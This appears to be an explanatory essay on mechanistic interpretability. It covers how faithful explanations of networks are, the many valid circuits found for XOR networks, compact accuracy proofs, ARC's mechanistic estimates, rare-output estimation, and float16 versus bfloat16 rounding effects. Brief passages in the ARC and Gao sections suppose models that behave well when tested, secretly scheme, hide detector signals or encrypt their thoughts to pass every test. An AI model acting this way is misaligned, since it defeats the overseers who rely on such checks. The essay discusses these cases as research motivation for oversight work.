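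If a network computes *a* + *b* in a middle layer before adding *c*, an explanation that starts with *b* + *c* is behaviourally faithful but fails the stricter requirement of matching the network's mechanism. For the input (1, 2, 3), it predicts 5 at the middle layer, where the network has 3. An explanation also has to specify where in the network each step takes place, so that its intermediate values can be compared with the network's.

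Read literally, though, this definition would not exclude Olah's memorising transcoder. His network has one layer, and the transcoder produces the right activations at the end of that layer for the repeated point. The definition compares activations between layers, but the transcoder's unfaithful step is within the layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the explanation's causal structure should match the model's at each stage. This would exclude the transcoder if causal structure includes how each output depends on each input.

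Ayonrinde and Jaburi base the definition on what they call an ur-explanation, an ideal account of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. Researchers cannot directly compare their own explanations with this ideal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore borrow an argument from realists in the philosophy of science, who say that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if the theories were not roughly true. They argue similarly that if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations act as representations when researchers intervene on them, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation were wrong. They conclude that such an explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation, and that the ur-explanation is unique.

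The coincidence is strange only if wrong explanations rarely succeed. To find out how often several explanations succeed, we would have to list and test every candidate explanation, which is possible only for a tiny network.

### Counting the explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks that compute simple logical functions. Their main example is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, using the two approaches researchers usually take.

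They first listed every circuit in the network and ran each one alone. For each circuit that computed XOR without error, they looked for every way to label its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 85 such circuits with an average of 535.8 labellings each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. They tested these groups with interchange interventions. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to map them onto it. These maps were far simpler than the unrestricted ones that can fit almost any algorithm to a network.

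As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. The first search's figures are, if anything, too low, because the researchers skipped the larger circuits to keep the search manageable.

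It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, and a language model has many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

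Later researchers have looked at pretrained models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different parts carried out the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes tests of every subset of a chosen group of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that varying seven defensible choices in the analysis produced circuits that were not interchangeable in function. This result is more troubling because circuits that do the same thing with different parts may still share one mechanism, but that is much harder to claim of circuits that behave differently.

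Preferring the smallest circuit does not solve the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two internal nodes, *A* and *B*, which both copy the input, and an output that is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only *A* always gives the right output, and so does one with only *B*. The two circuits are the same size, so neither faithfulness nor size distinguishes them. Changing one node at a time exposes the node that each circuit is missing, much as Wang and colleagues' completeness test does. Only the larger circuit, which includes both nodes, passes every test.

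### Same at what level

Some of these differences may not be differences of mechanism. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, moves their weights, but the network still computes the same thing in the same way. A layer of ten neurons has more than 3.6 million such equivalent orderings. Doubling the weights and bias going into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights coming out also leaves the network's output unchanged, since ReLU(2*x*)/2 = ReLU(*x*). But the neuron's activation is now twice as large, so an explanation that matched the old activation no longer matches. If "the same mechanism" meant the same weights or the same activations, each of these changes would produce a new mechanism.

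This was one of Olah's reasons for using the Jacobian. In a layer of ReLU neurons, the Jacobian is the sum, over the active neurons, of each neuron's output weights multiplied by its input weights. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, and the doubling and halving cancel out, so neither change affects the Jacobian.

But the Jacobian cannot detect every difference in mechanism, because it depends only on how a layer's outputs vary with its inputs. A layer that also has a direct path for its input could compute absolute values as 2·ReLU(*x*) − *x*. This is a different calculation from ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), but it gives the same output for every *x*, so the two have the same Jacobian wherever it is defined. Comparing Jacobians therefore exposes a substitute that would go wrong on nearby inputs, but not one that gives the right output everywhere by a different method, as with the two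 ways of sorting a list.

One reply is that two mechanisms are the same or different only at a given level of description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three levels proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and how the hardware carries the algorithm out. Explanatory faithfulness concerns the algorithm. Swapping neurons changes how the network carries out its algorithm, but not the algorithm itself. Insertion sort and merge sort compute the same thing with different algorithms.

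Williams and colleagues hold that no single level is the correct one. They think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, so the best choice may differ between someone who wants to control outputs and someone who wants to detect deception. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* argues formally that a circuit must have more than one interpretation, because an interpretation depends on the variables one chooses to describe the network.

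Méloux and colleagues anticipated this reply. They agree that explanations at different levels can coexist, so they fixed the level by allowing only logic gates. Even so, their details for one XOR network suggest that the level still explains part of the result. Four algorithms fitted this network. One computes "at least one input is true, and not both", and another computes "it is not the case that both are true or neither is". These are the same condition in different words, and the two algorithms use the same neurons with the labels for true and false reversed. The other two add a redundant step.

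Other explanations came from forcing graded activations into two categories. In one circuit, a neuron's activation is highest when neither input is true, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. The neuron computes "not both" if the cut-off between "off" and "on" is low, and "neither" if it is high. These labels contradict each other, but a three-valued description, in which the neuron tracks how many inputs are true, would fit the activations without a cut-off.

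This does not explain away all of the explanations they found. Two different neurons in the same network can both serve as "at least one input is true", and the network may rely on either or both. Further interventions could help determine which. An explanation can also be false at the level researchers have chosen. The memorising transcoder gives a false account of how the outputs depend on the inputs around *p*, and no reordering or rescaling of its neurons would make that account true.

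## Judging an explanation by what can be derived or done with it

Researchers can avoid some of the dispute over what counts as the same mechanism by asking what an explanation is useful for. Some judge it by what they can derive from it about the network, such as how often the network is right. Others ask whether it helps with a practical task, even if it leaves out most of what the network does.

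### Proving that a network is accurate

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of networks to prove lower bounds on their accuracy, such as "this network is right on at least 95% of inputs". A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high bound with a short proof. Without understanding the network, one can still prove its exact accuracy by running it on every possible input, but that proof is extremely long. Proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no work.

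Each proof has two parts. The first is a computation *C* that takes the network's weights and returns a number *b*. The second is a mathematical argument that *b* never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short compared with the computation, so the number of arithmetic operations in *C* is a reasonable measure of the proof's length. The bound's tightness is *b* divided by the true accuracy.

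The researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network had one attention head and no MLPs, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The networks all work in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. For the input 12, 40, 39, 17, about 77% of the attention therefore goes to 40 and nearly all the rest to 39. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

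There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Gross and colleagues avoided checking all of them by proving that a network of this type must be right on an input if it is right on all the simpler inputs derived from it. For the input 12, 40, 5, 17, the simpler inputs are those that keep 40 as the largest number and 17 as the last, and use at most one other number from the original, such as 12, 40, 12, 17 and 5, 40, 5, 17. The proof therefore only has to consider combinations of at most three numbers.

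Still shorter proofs consider two numbers at a time and assume the worst about how the results combine. This can make the bound much looser. Suppose one part of a network contributes *y* to a score and another contributes 10 − *y*, where *y* is between 0 and 10. The total is always 10, but a proof that minimizes each part separately gets a lower bound of 0, because it uses *y* = 0 for the first part and *y* = 10 for the second. Someone who knows that the second part depends mainly on *y* can move that dependence into the first part before taking the minimum, which gives a much better bound.

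| Proof | Proven accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Consider three numbers at a time | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Consider two at a time, with the adjustment for shared values | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Consider two at a time, without the adjustment | 34.9% | 2 million |

Gross and colleagues compare their proofs to a worst-case ablation. A proof has to allow for the most damaging value each unexplained part could take, so everything the explanation leaves out counts against it.

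They also checked whether more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Some of their proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. This assumption fits some of the 151 networks better than others, and the bounds tended to be tighter where it fit better, even when the proofs were equally long. But the relationship was loose. Even for the type of proof that showed it most clearly, the quality of the fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness.

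Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs as a way to evaluate any causal explanation, because they measure accuracy and simplicity together. A high score is hard to dismiss, since the bound holds whether or not anyone finds the explanation convincing. But a low score may mean either that the explanation is wrong or only that nobody can prove that the parts it leaves out are harmless.

Small errors make this problem worse. If ten steps in a calculation can each be off by 1 in either direction, the total will typically be off by about 3, but a proof has to allow for 10. In the networks Gross and colleagues studied, several matrices multiply together to produce the attention scores. Simplifying their product caused only a small error. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, their estimate of the total error was orders of magnitude too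 large, and the proof became useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem will be much worse in networks with many layers than in theirs, which had only one.

### Estimates that do not rely on sampling

One way around this problem is to ask for a good estimate instead of a guarantee. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, regards an explanation of a network as a "mechanistic estimate" of how well the network performs. Such an estimate is deduced from the network's structure, and the deduction may include plausible assumptions, for example that two quantities are independent if there is no known connection between them.

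Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how much this could help. Suppose a model's output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas observing one catastrophe would take around 10¹⁸.

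ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its researchers illustrate the idea with a network that takes a string of bits and outputs 0 or 1. Suppose the strings have 20 bits, and a rough analysis suggests that the average output is 0. Someone then runs the network on 100 strings and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average at about 1. A mechanistic method would count those 100 outputs but keep the estimate of 0 for the other million or so strings, giving an average of about 0.0001. It would revise the estimate for the unchecked strings only if there were a structural reason to.

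This seems perverse when the network really does always output 1. ARC thinks there must then be a short explanation of this fact, and that the method should find the right answer once it has the explanation. ARC is this strict because a deceptive model could behave well on every input anyone tries. An estimate that never treats those inputs as representative would be harder for such a model to manipulate.

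*Competing with sampling* turns this into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Averaging a network's output over 1/*ε*² sampled inputs estimates its true average with an expected squared error of *ε*² times the output's variance. For *ε* = 0.01, this takes 10,000 runs. The conjecture is that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the network itself, that lets a mechanistic method estimate the average at least as accurately in the same time.

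The conjecture as stated so far has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by dividing each input into two parts and requiring the method to estimate the average output for a randomly chosen first part. The explanation is too short to list the answers for every possible first part.

An explanation can be excellent by ARC's standard even if a human reader learns nothing from it. This is a big departure from the rest of the field. ARC expects that explanations of real networks could be as large as the networks and just as incomprehensible to people, so an algorithm would have to use them.

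### How far this has got: 32 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tests these ideas on very small networks, which it made public in January 2026. *AlgZoo* describes these networks, which have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks. The task ARC has studied most is finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The networks for this task read the list one number at a time and update their hidden neurons after each number.

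The smallest of the three networks that *AlgZoo* analyses has two hidden neurons and 10 parameters, and handles lists of two numbers. A simplified version, with weights the researchers chose by hand, shows how it works. After reading *x*₀, the neurons hold ReLU(*x*₀) and ReLU(−*x*₀). Each neuron then subtracts its own value and adds the other's, and the new number *x*₁ raises the first and lowers the second. For the list 3, 5, the neurons first hold 3 and 0, and then

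ReLU(−3 + 0 + 5) = 2 and ReLU(3 − 0 − 5) = 0.

The first neuron raises the score for the first position and the second neuron raises the score for the second, so the network correctly picks the 3. For the list 5, 3, the neurons have values of 0 and 2, and the network picks the second position.

The trained network has slightly different weights and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. The researchers showed that the gap between its two logits is always *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive and depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the larger coefficient pushes the answer in the right direction. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2,048. From this they calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the accuracy this precisely by sampling would have taken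 tens of thousands of runs.

ARC has a second, stricter standard called surprise accounting, which counts how much luck an explanation leaves unexplained. Checking whether a weight is positive or negative adds one bit, because it could have been either. Finding that two numbers agree to 1 part in 2,048 adds 11 bits. The explanation of this network has a total of 40 bits, with 14 from checks on individual weights, 4 from the four regions and 22 from the two near-equalities. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights, and it thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this condition.

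The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region separately would have been too long to count as an explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the work. Their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. They think they understand the network more or less fully, though they are less sure than they are about the smaller one.

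They did not succeed with a network of 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time, but they worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. One tracks the largest number before the latest one, and another records how much the latest number raised that maximum. Others track a maximum that leaves out one particular number. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

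Using this idea, the researchers built a network by hand that was right 99% of the time. They know a more accurate way to do the task than the trained network's, but still don't know how the trained network does it. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections, and the researchers could not match them to neurons in the hand-built version. An account of five neurons would count as a success in many papers. ARC considers it incomplete because nobody can calculate the network's accuracy from it, and says that an estimate as good as sampling would be a major breakthrough.

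ARC argues that large language models can easily do these tasks, so nobody can fully understand a language model without first being able to understand networks like these. This is plausible but not certain, because a larger network has more neurons to spare and might do the same task in a tidier way. The failure at 432 parameters is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain a model with billions of parameters completely.

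### Outputs too rare to sample

Accuracy is easy to check by sampling, so a better way to estimate it would not be very valuable by itself. The method would be more useful for outputs too rare to sample. If a model does something dangerous on one input in a billion, a test with 65,000 random inputs will almost certainly miss it, but the model may well do it once many people are using it.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in language models with one, two and four layers. They generated random text of eight kinds, such as fragments of Python code, and estimated how often a given token would get the highest logit. The tokens they chose did so between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but they limited each method they tested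 to 65,536 runs.

Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the token. They draw inputs from a distribution that favours the token, then correct for this, so an input drawn 1,000 times more often than usual counts a thousandth as much. The more mechanistic of the other two methods splits the model's final activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the samples. It then assumes that the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into over 4 billion artificial ones.

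Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, but searching for inputs generally worked best. This was a setback for the hope that looking inside a model would give better estimates. Wu and Hilton remained interested in looking inside the model because a search fails when it finds no suitable input. Training a model to reduce search-based estimates would also amount to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model on them.

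Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticise how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. The original score was undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that can handle zeros and lets users set how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. They also developed a method that reaches a rare event in stages. For example, if each of nine stages has a probability of one in ten given the stage before, the event has a probability of one in a billion.

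When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, their method did better than recombining activations in two of the three models and about as well in the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombining activations could do better because it tends to overestimate. Which method is better therefore depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm is worse. Both methods use only the activations just before the output, without accounting for how earlier layers produced them, so their success is little evidence of whether an explanation of the whole network would help.

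A method that follows the computation through every layer has worked well, but only on untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks made only of MLP layers, with random weights, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Without running the network on any input, their method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates an approximate distribution for each layer's activations in turn. It tracks the average activations, how activations vary together, and the simplest ways their distribution departs from a bell curve.

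For a network of fixed depth and width *n* whose non-linear steps are polynomials, the method provably reaches an error of about *ε* in on the order of *n*/*ε*² operations if *ε* is small enough, compared with *n*²/*ε*² for sampling. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was sometimes over 100 times more efficient than sampling. It did particularly well on rare events. With as much computation as 5,695 samples would need, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%, whereas that many samples would usually contain no example of such an event. The method did less well on deeper networks, and it often took longer to run than sampling despite using fewer operations, because the researchers had not optimised the code.

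The method ignores complicated relationships between neurons, which training can make important. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction, with trained networks as the harder second step. ARC hopes to watch a network during training and record each new piece of structure as it appears. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

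### Useful without being complete

ARC wants complete explanations but does not need people to understand them. Researchers who call their approach pragmatic, including Google DeepMind's interpretability team since late 2025, will accept a partial explanation if it helps with a task.

Much of the disagreement goes back to *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue from when GPT-4 was new. The participants broadly agreed that the field was not yet practically useful. One wanted researchers to do something useful with interpretability and compare the results with those of other methods. Another thought it might be enough to explain an important part of a model, or just the gist of it, and suggested studying why models refuse some requests or make things up, then using the findings to change that behaviour.

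They disagreed about how much a partial explanation could leave out. Suppose the loss is 10 for an ablated model, 3 for a weak model and 2 for a strong one. An explanation of the strong model that covers only what the weak model can also do recovers 7 of the 8 points of loss between the ablated and strong models, or about 88%. But it misses everything that makes the strong model stronger, which may include whatever makes it dangerous. The sceptic estimated, without double-checking the figures, that an explanation of GPT-4 would have to account for at least 98% of its performance to avoid describing something more like GPT-3.5.

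Existing explanations fell far short of this. The participants thought that replacing induction heads with code that does strict induction would recover perhaps 10–20% of the heads' effect on the loss. One of the best examples they could think of was a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of words the model would otherwise repeat. One explanation of this head accounted for 77% of its effect, but a more specific explanation accounted for only 30–40%.

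The defender of partial explanations replied that GPT-4 is much better than GPT-3.5 in a few crucial places, rather than slightly better at everything, so explaining those places could be valuable even if the overall percentage was low. This is a good argument for studying particular behaviours, as long as researchers know which ones matter. It doesn't help anyone who wants to rule out a dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought of, and the defender agreed that doing so might require an explanation that covers 99.9%.

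The dialogue also includes a proposed test of whether an explanation is useful. Researchers would choose a task that a large model does far better than a small one, explain how the large model does it, and use that explanation to improve the small model. The goal would be to close 80% of the gap between them. An explanation that covered only what both models can do would fail this test, no matter how much of the loss it recovered.

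However, an explanation can help with a task without being faithful, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted punctuation. The sceptic in the dialogue accepted this and thought researchers could come to trust a method moderately if it proved useful in varied circumstances, even without checking the mechanism. The risk is that nobody knows which new circumstances would make the method fail.

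### The case for ambition

This risk is central to Leo Gao's argument in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse models at OpenAI but was speaking only for himself, compares pragmatic methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works, without knowing when the problem will return. He expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones, and thinks that if people understand why a method works, it is more likely to carry over to those systems, or at least to fail with some warning.

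He also thinks that full understanding would help researchers decide between explanations that are hard to tell apart by observing a model's behaviour, for example when they want to know whether it is secretly scheming against its developers. Similarly, programmers can look for a bug by printing a few values at a time, but each value reveals little and together they may mislead. A debugger, which lets them inspect the running program, often exposes several wrong assumptions at once.

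Gao concedes that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but argues that the field can still make progress because it has demanding tests. One is to replace a feature's activations with the values that a written explanation of the feature predicts, and check whether the model still works. Another is Redwood's causal scrubbing. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, which Gao sees as an opportunity because it leaves a lot of room for improvement.

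He thinks the main obstacle is social. A researcher who uses a stricter test may do a lot of extra work to get a result that looks no more impressive than earlier ones, so he wants the field to value rigour more. As evidence of progress, he notes that the circuit for the John and Mary task had 26 whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, while his team's sparse models handle tasks of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models to be interpretable instead of explaining an existing one. He hopes the same approach could eventually produce an interpretable GPT-1, from which researchers might learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

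One commenter objected that complete understanding is impossible because AI systems learn much of the world's detail, and no human mind can hold it all. Looking up only the details relevant to a particular question would not help. To be certain of the answer, one would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network could change it, which requires the full detail.

The commenter considered a weaker goal of using good but inconclusive arguments to get more reliable answers than pragmatic methods provide. But backup and negative heads, like those in GPT-2 small, make it hard to be confident in such arguments. The commenter also asked why anyone would still call this goal ambitious. Still, they liked most of the research Gao described and wanted it to continue.

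ARC's approach avoids part of this objection, because an algorithm can use an explanation that is too large for a person to remember. The explanation must still be detailed, and ARC allows it to be about as long as the network itself.

Gao's supporters in the discussion mostly defended the value of trying to understand models completely. One argued that pragmatic methods tend to find an internal sign of bad behaviour, then select or train models to reduce it. This favours models that hide the sign without changing the behaviour. Ambitious methods might hold up better under this pressure, and might also help developers find and fix the cause. Another supporter warned that in the worst case an AI could encrypt its thoughts and pass every test. Neither showed that complete understanding is possible, but the first argument depends only on a deeper explanation being harder to evade than a shallow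 one.

### What would count as evidence

Researchers could test that claim by training models to avoid setting off a simple detector and then checking whether a more complete explanation still revealed the behaviour. If it did, this would be strong evidence for the ambitious side. If the detector and the explanation both failed after about the same amount of training, completeness would have added little protection.

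ARC has also challenged ambitious researchers to estimate the accuracy of its 432-parameter network as efficiently as sampling does. To prevent a lucky guess from succeeding, it suggests adding random noise to the weights and averaging the method's error over many noisy copies of the network. Success would show that the failure at this size can be overcome, though it would not prove that the approach works for language models. Scores above zero on the strictest tests would be encouraging for similar reasons, especially if they rose without researchers making the models smaller or simpler.

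The strongest evidence for the pragmatic side would be partial explanations that outperform methods that don't use interpretability, including on new models and unfamiliar inputs. Comparisons like Wu and Hilton's are useful because they can show that methods that look inside the model do worse. A partial explanation that worked only on the model it was developed for would support Gao's worry.

A lack of progress in the ambitious programme would be harder to interpret. The supporter who raised the problem of hidden signs considers research promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. By that standard, a few more years of zero scores on the strictest tests would not refute the programme, but they would matter a great deal to anyone who expects to need its results sooner.

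## How close the outputs must be: float16, float32 and rounding

Any test of whether an explanation matches a network's outputs needs a tolerance, and one way to set it is to look at how much the outputs change with the number format. Developers often train a language model in one format and run it in another to save memory, and the float16 and float32 versions of a model give slightly different logits. If we treat the two versions as the same network, an explanation can differ from both by about that much and still count as a match. Otherwise, an explanation that exactly matches one version is wrong about the other.

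### The steps between numbers

These formats store a number as a sign, an exponent and a fraction, much like scientific notation in base two. The exponent places the number in a range, such as 16 to 32, and the fraction divides that range into equal steps. Ten fraction bits give 1,024 steps. Bfloat16, another 16-bit format, has coarser steps than float16 but can hold much larger numbers.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Step between 16 and 32 | Largest number |
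|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 23 | about 0.000002 | about 3 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 1/64 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 1/8 | about 3 × 10³⁸ |

Suppose a network's two highest logits are 20.003 and 20.006. In float32, the token with 20.006 ranks first. Float16 has no number between 20 and 20.015625, so both logits round to 20, and which token ranks first depends on how the software breaks ties.

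Rounding also makes the order of addition matter. Between 2048 and 4096, float16 numbers are 2 apart. The sum 2048 + 1 falls halfway between two of them, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 2048. Adding another 1 gives 2048 again, so (2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048. But 1 + 1 is exactly 2, so 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050. A network computes its activations by adding thousands of products, and the chip may add them in a different order from one run to the next.

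Float32 reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two different orders gives results that differ in the last bits, even in float32. With 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, the order affects the result in bfloat16 but not in float32. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078, the next value after 1 that bfloat16 can represent. If they are added to 1 one at a time, each is too small to change it.

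### How one token changes the rest

These differences are tiny, but they can change which token a language model chooses. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so once two versions choose different tokens, they continue from different texts. This can happen even with greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit instead of sampling at random.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models in bfloat16 and float16 on the same chip. With TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), the two versions gave identical answers to only 41% of maths problems and 30–36% of programming problems, even though answers were at most 256 tokens long. When both versions ran in float32, all the answers were identical. Float16 is closer to float32 than to bfloat16, and in a separate test TinyLlama's float16 and float32 answers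 agreed 88% of the time.

A token loses its lead when a competitor gains on it by more than the original gap. If *z*(*v*) is the logit of token *v* in one format, Δ*z*(*v*) is its change in the other format, and *w* is the original winner, then some token *v* overtakes *w* exactly when

Δ*z*(*v*) − Δ*z*(*w*) > *z*(*w*) − *z*(*v*).

A typical logit in TinyLlama changed by about 0.026 between the two formats. A change that small can alter which logit is largest when the top two are 0.02 apart, but not when they are 5 apart. On 30 of the 59 maths problems where the answers differed, the top two logits were exactly tied in bfloat16 at the point where the answers diverged. Where the answers agreed, the typical lead was about 5.9. The rounding errors inside the network were about equally large in both groups, so their size could not predict which answers would diverge.

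Yuan and colleagues found the same effect without changing the format. They ran models on 12 set-ups that differed in the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size (how many prompts the system processes together). For a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained to reason at length, accuracy on 30 competition maths problems had a standard deviation across the set-ups of about 9 percentage points in bfloat16, about 6 in float16 and zero in float32.

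The 9% figure amounts to fewer than three problems, because each problem on such a small test is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation in bfloat16 was about 1 point. The texts themselves varied far more, with over 90% of the problems in the larger set getting diverging answers in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in float32.

In one of their examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" was ahead, 46.65% to 46.64%. The first run's probabilities imply a logit gap of 0.125, exactly one bfloat16 step for numbers between 16 and 32. Lowering only the logit of "know" by one step reproduces the second run's probabilities almost exactly. A single difference in rounding therefore seems to explain the change of word.

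Users of commercial services can see such changes when they send the same prompt twice. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attributes them to varying server load, which changes the batch size and therefore affects how the software groups its additions. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes this explanation and finds it convincing. Many people had blamed chips that finish parallel calculations in an unpredictable order, but according to the lab, calculations that depend on that order rarely occur when a model is only producing text.

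Differing outputs are therefore an awkward reason to treat the float16 and float32 versions as two objects. By the same reasoning, a float16 network would be one object on a busy server and another on a quiet one, and each would need its own explanation. Interpretability researchers don't want that, and Goh's standard of "effectively identical" outputs already allowed for rounding.

There is still a case for counting the bfloat16 and float16 versions of a model as two objects. Their stored weights can differ as well as their arithmetic, because rounding a float32 weight to bfloat16 usually gives a different number from rounding it to float16. When Du and colleagues stored TinyLlama's weights in the two formats but did all the arithmetic in float32, about 12% of answers still differed. The differences can also matter to users. A version of Qwen with 3 billion parameters got 27 of 100 maths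 problems right in bfloat16 and 28 in float16, but it solved 9 problems only in bfloat16 and 10 only in float16.

However, different text can still produce the same result. On a set of programming problems, the same Qwen model wrote identical code in both formats only 26% of the time, but the two versions had the same pass-or-fail test result on almost 98% of problems.

For most purposes, then, it makes sense to treat the versions as one model whose outputs are slightly imprecise. When two tokens are nearly tied, an explanation should include that fact and the reason both have high logits, but it does not have to predict which one gets the higher logit.

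### Measuring explanations against rounding

If switching between float16 and float32 does not change what researchers are trying to explain, the size of the resulting difference in outputs is a natural guide for setting *ε*, the tolerance in a definition of faithfulness. An explanation whose outputs differ from the network's by no more than this amount is about as close to the network as the network's outputs in one format are to its outputs in the other.

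The smallest part of the difference can be calculated. For logits between −32 and 32, rounding to float16 moves each logit by at most half a step, or 1/128. Two logits can move in opposite directions, so the gap between them changes by at most 1/64. If two tokens are equally likely and the gap between their logits shifts by *δ*, the KL divergence is

ln cosh(*δ*/2) ≈ *δ*²/8,

which is about 0.00003 nats for *δ* = 1/64. Two equally likely tokens are also the worst case. A standard result in probability, Hoeffding's lemma, implies that the divergence cannot exceed *δ*²/8 for any set of probabilities if no gap between two logits changes by more than *δ*. In bfloat16, where *δ* can be 1/8, the limit is about 0.002 nats. The switch from "know" to "have" cost about that much.

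This calculation covers only the rounding of finished logits. Errors from earlier in the network add to it, and their effect has to be measured. llama.cpp is software that runs language models, and *Perplexity*, the documentation for one of its testing tools, compares the bfloat16 and float16 versions of Llama 3 8B on the same Wikipedia text. The KL divergence averaged 0.000025 nats per token and never exceeded about 0.012. Both versions had the same top token 99.74% of the time.

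The comparison leaves out the last rounding step, because the software keeps the logits in float32. It may also understate the difference for other models. Meta released Llama 3 in bfloat16, and a bfloat16 number fits exactly into float16 unless it is very large or very small, so converting the weights to float16 changed few of them. A model with float32 weights would lose more precision.

Agreement on 99.74% of tokens is consistent with the frequent disagreements over whole answers. If each token had an independent 0.26% chance of differing, about half of all 256-token answers and 93% of 1,000-token answers would diverge somewhere. Researchers who compare an explanation with a network should therefore give both the same text and compare their predictions token by token. If each generates its own answer, a single near-tie between tokens can make the answers diverge and a good explanation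 look bad.

The same documentation gives figures for quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits, and these help show what larger divergences mean. The bit counts in the table are nominal, since the formats also store some extra information.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Compared with | Mean KL divergence (nats) | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | bfloat16 | 0.000025 | 99.7% |
| 8-bit | float16 | 0.0014 | 97.7% |
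| 6-bit | float16 | 0.0055 | 96.0% |
| 4-bit | float16 | 0.031 | 91.9% |
| 2-bit | float16 | 0.45 | 71.1% |
| 1-bit | float16 | about 2.2 | not reported |

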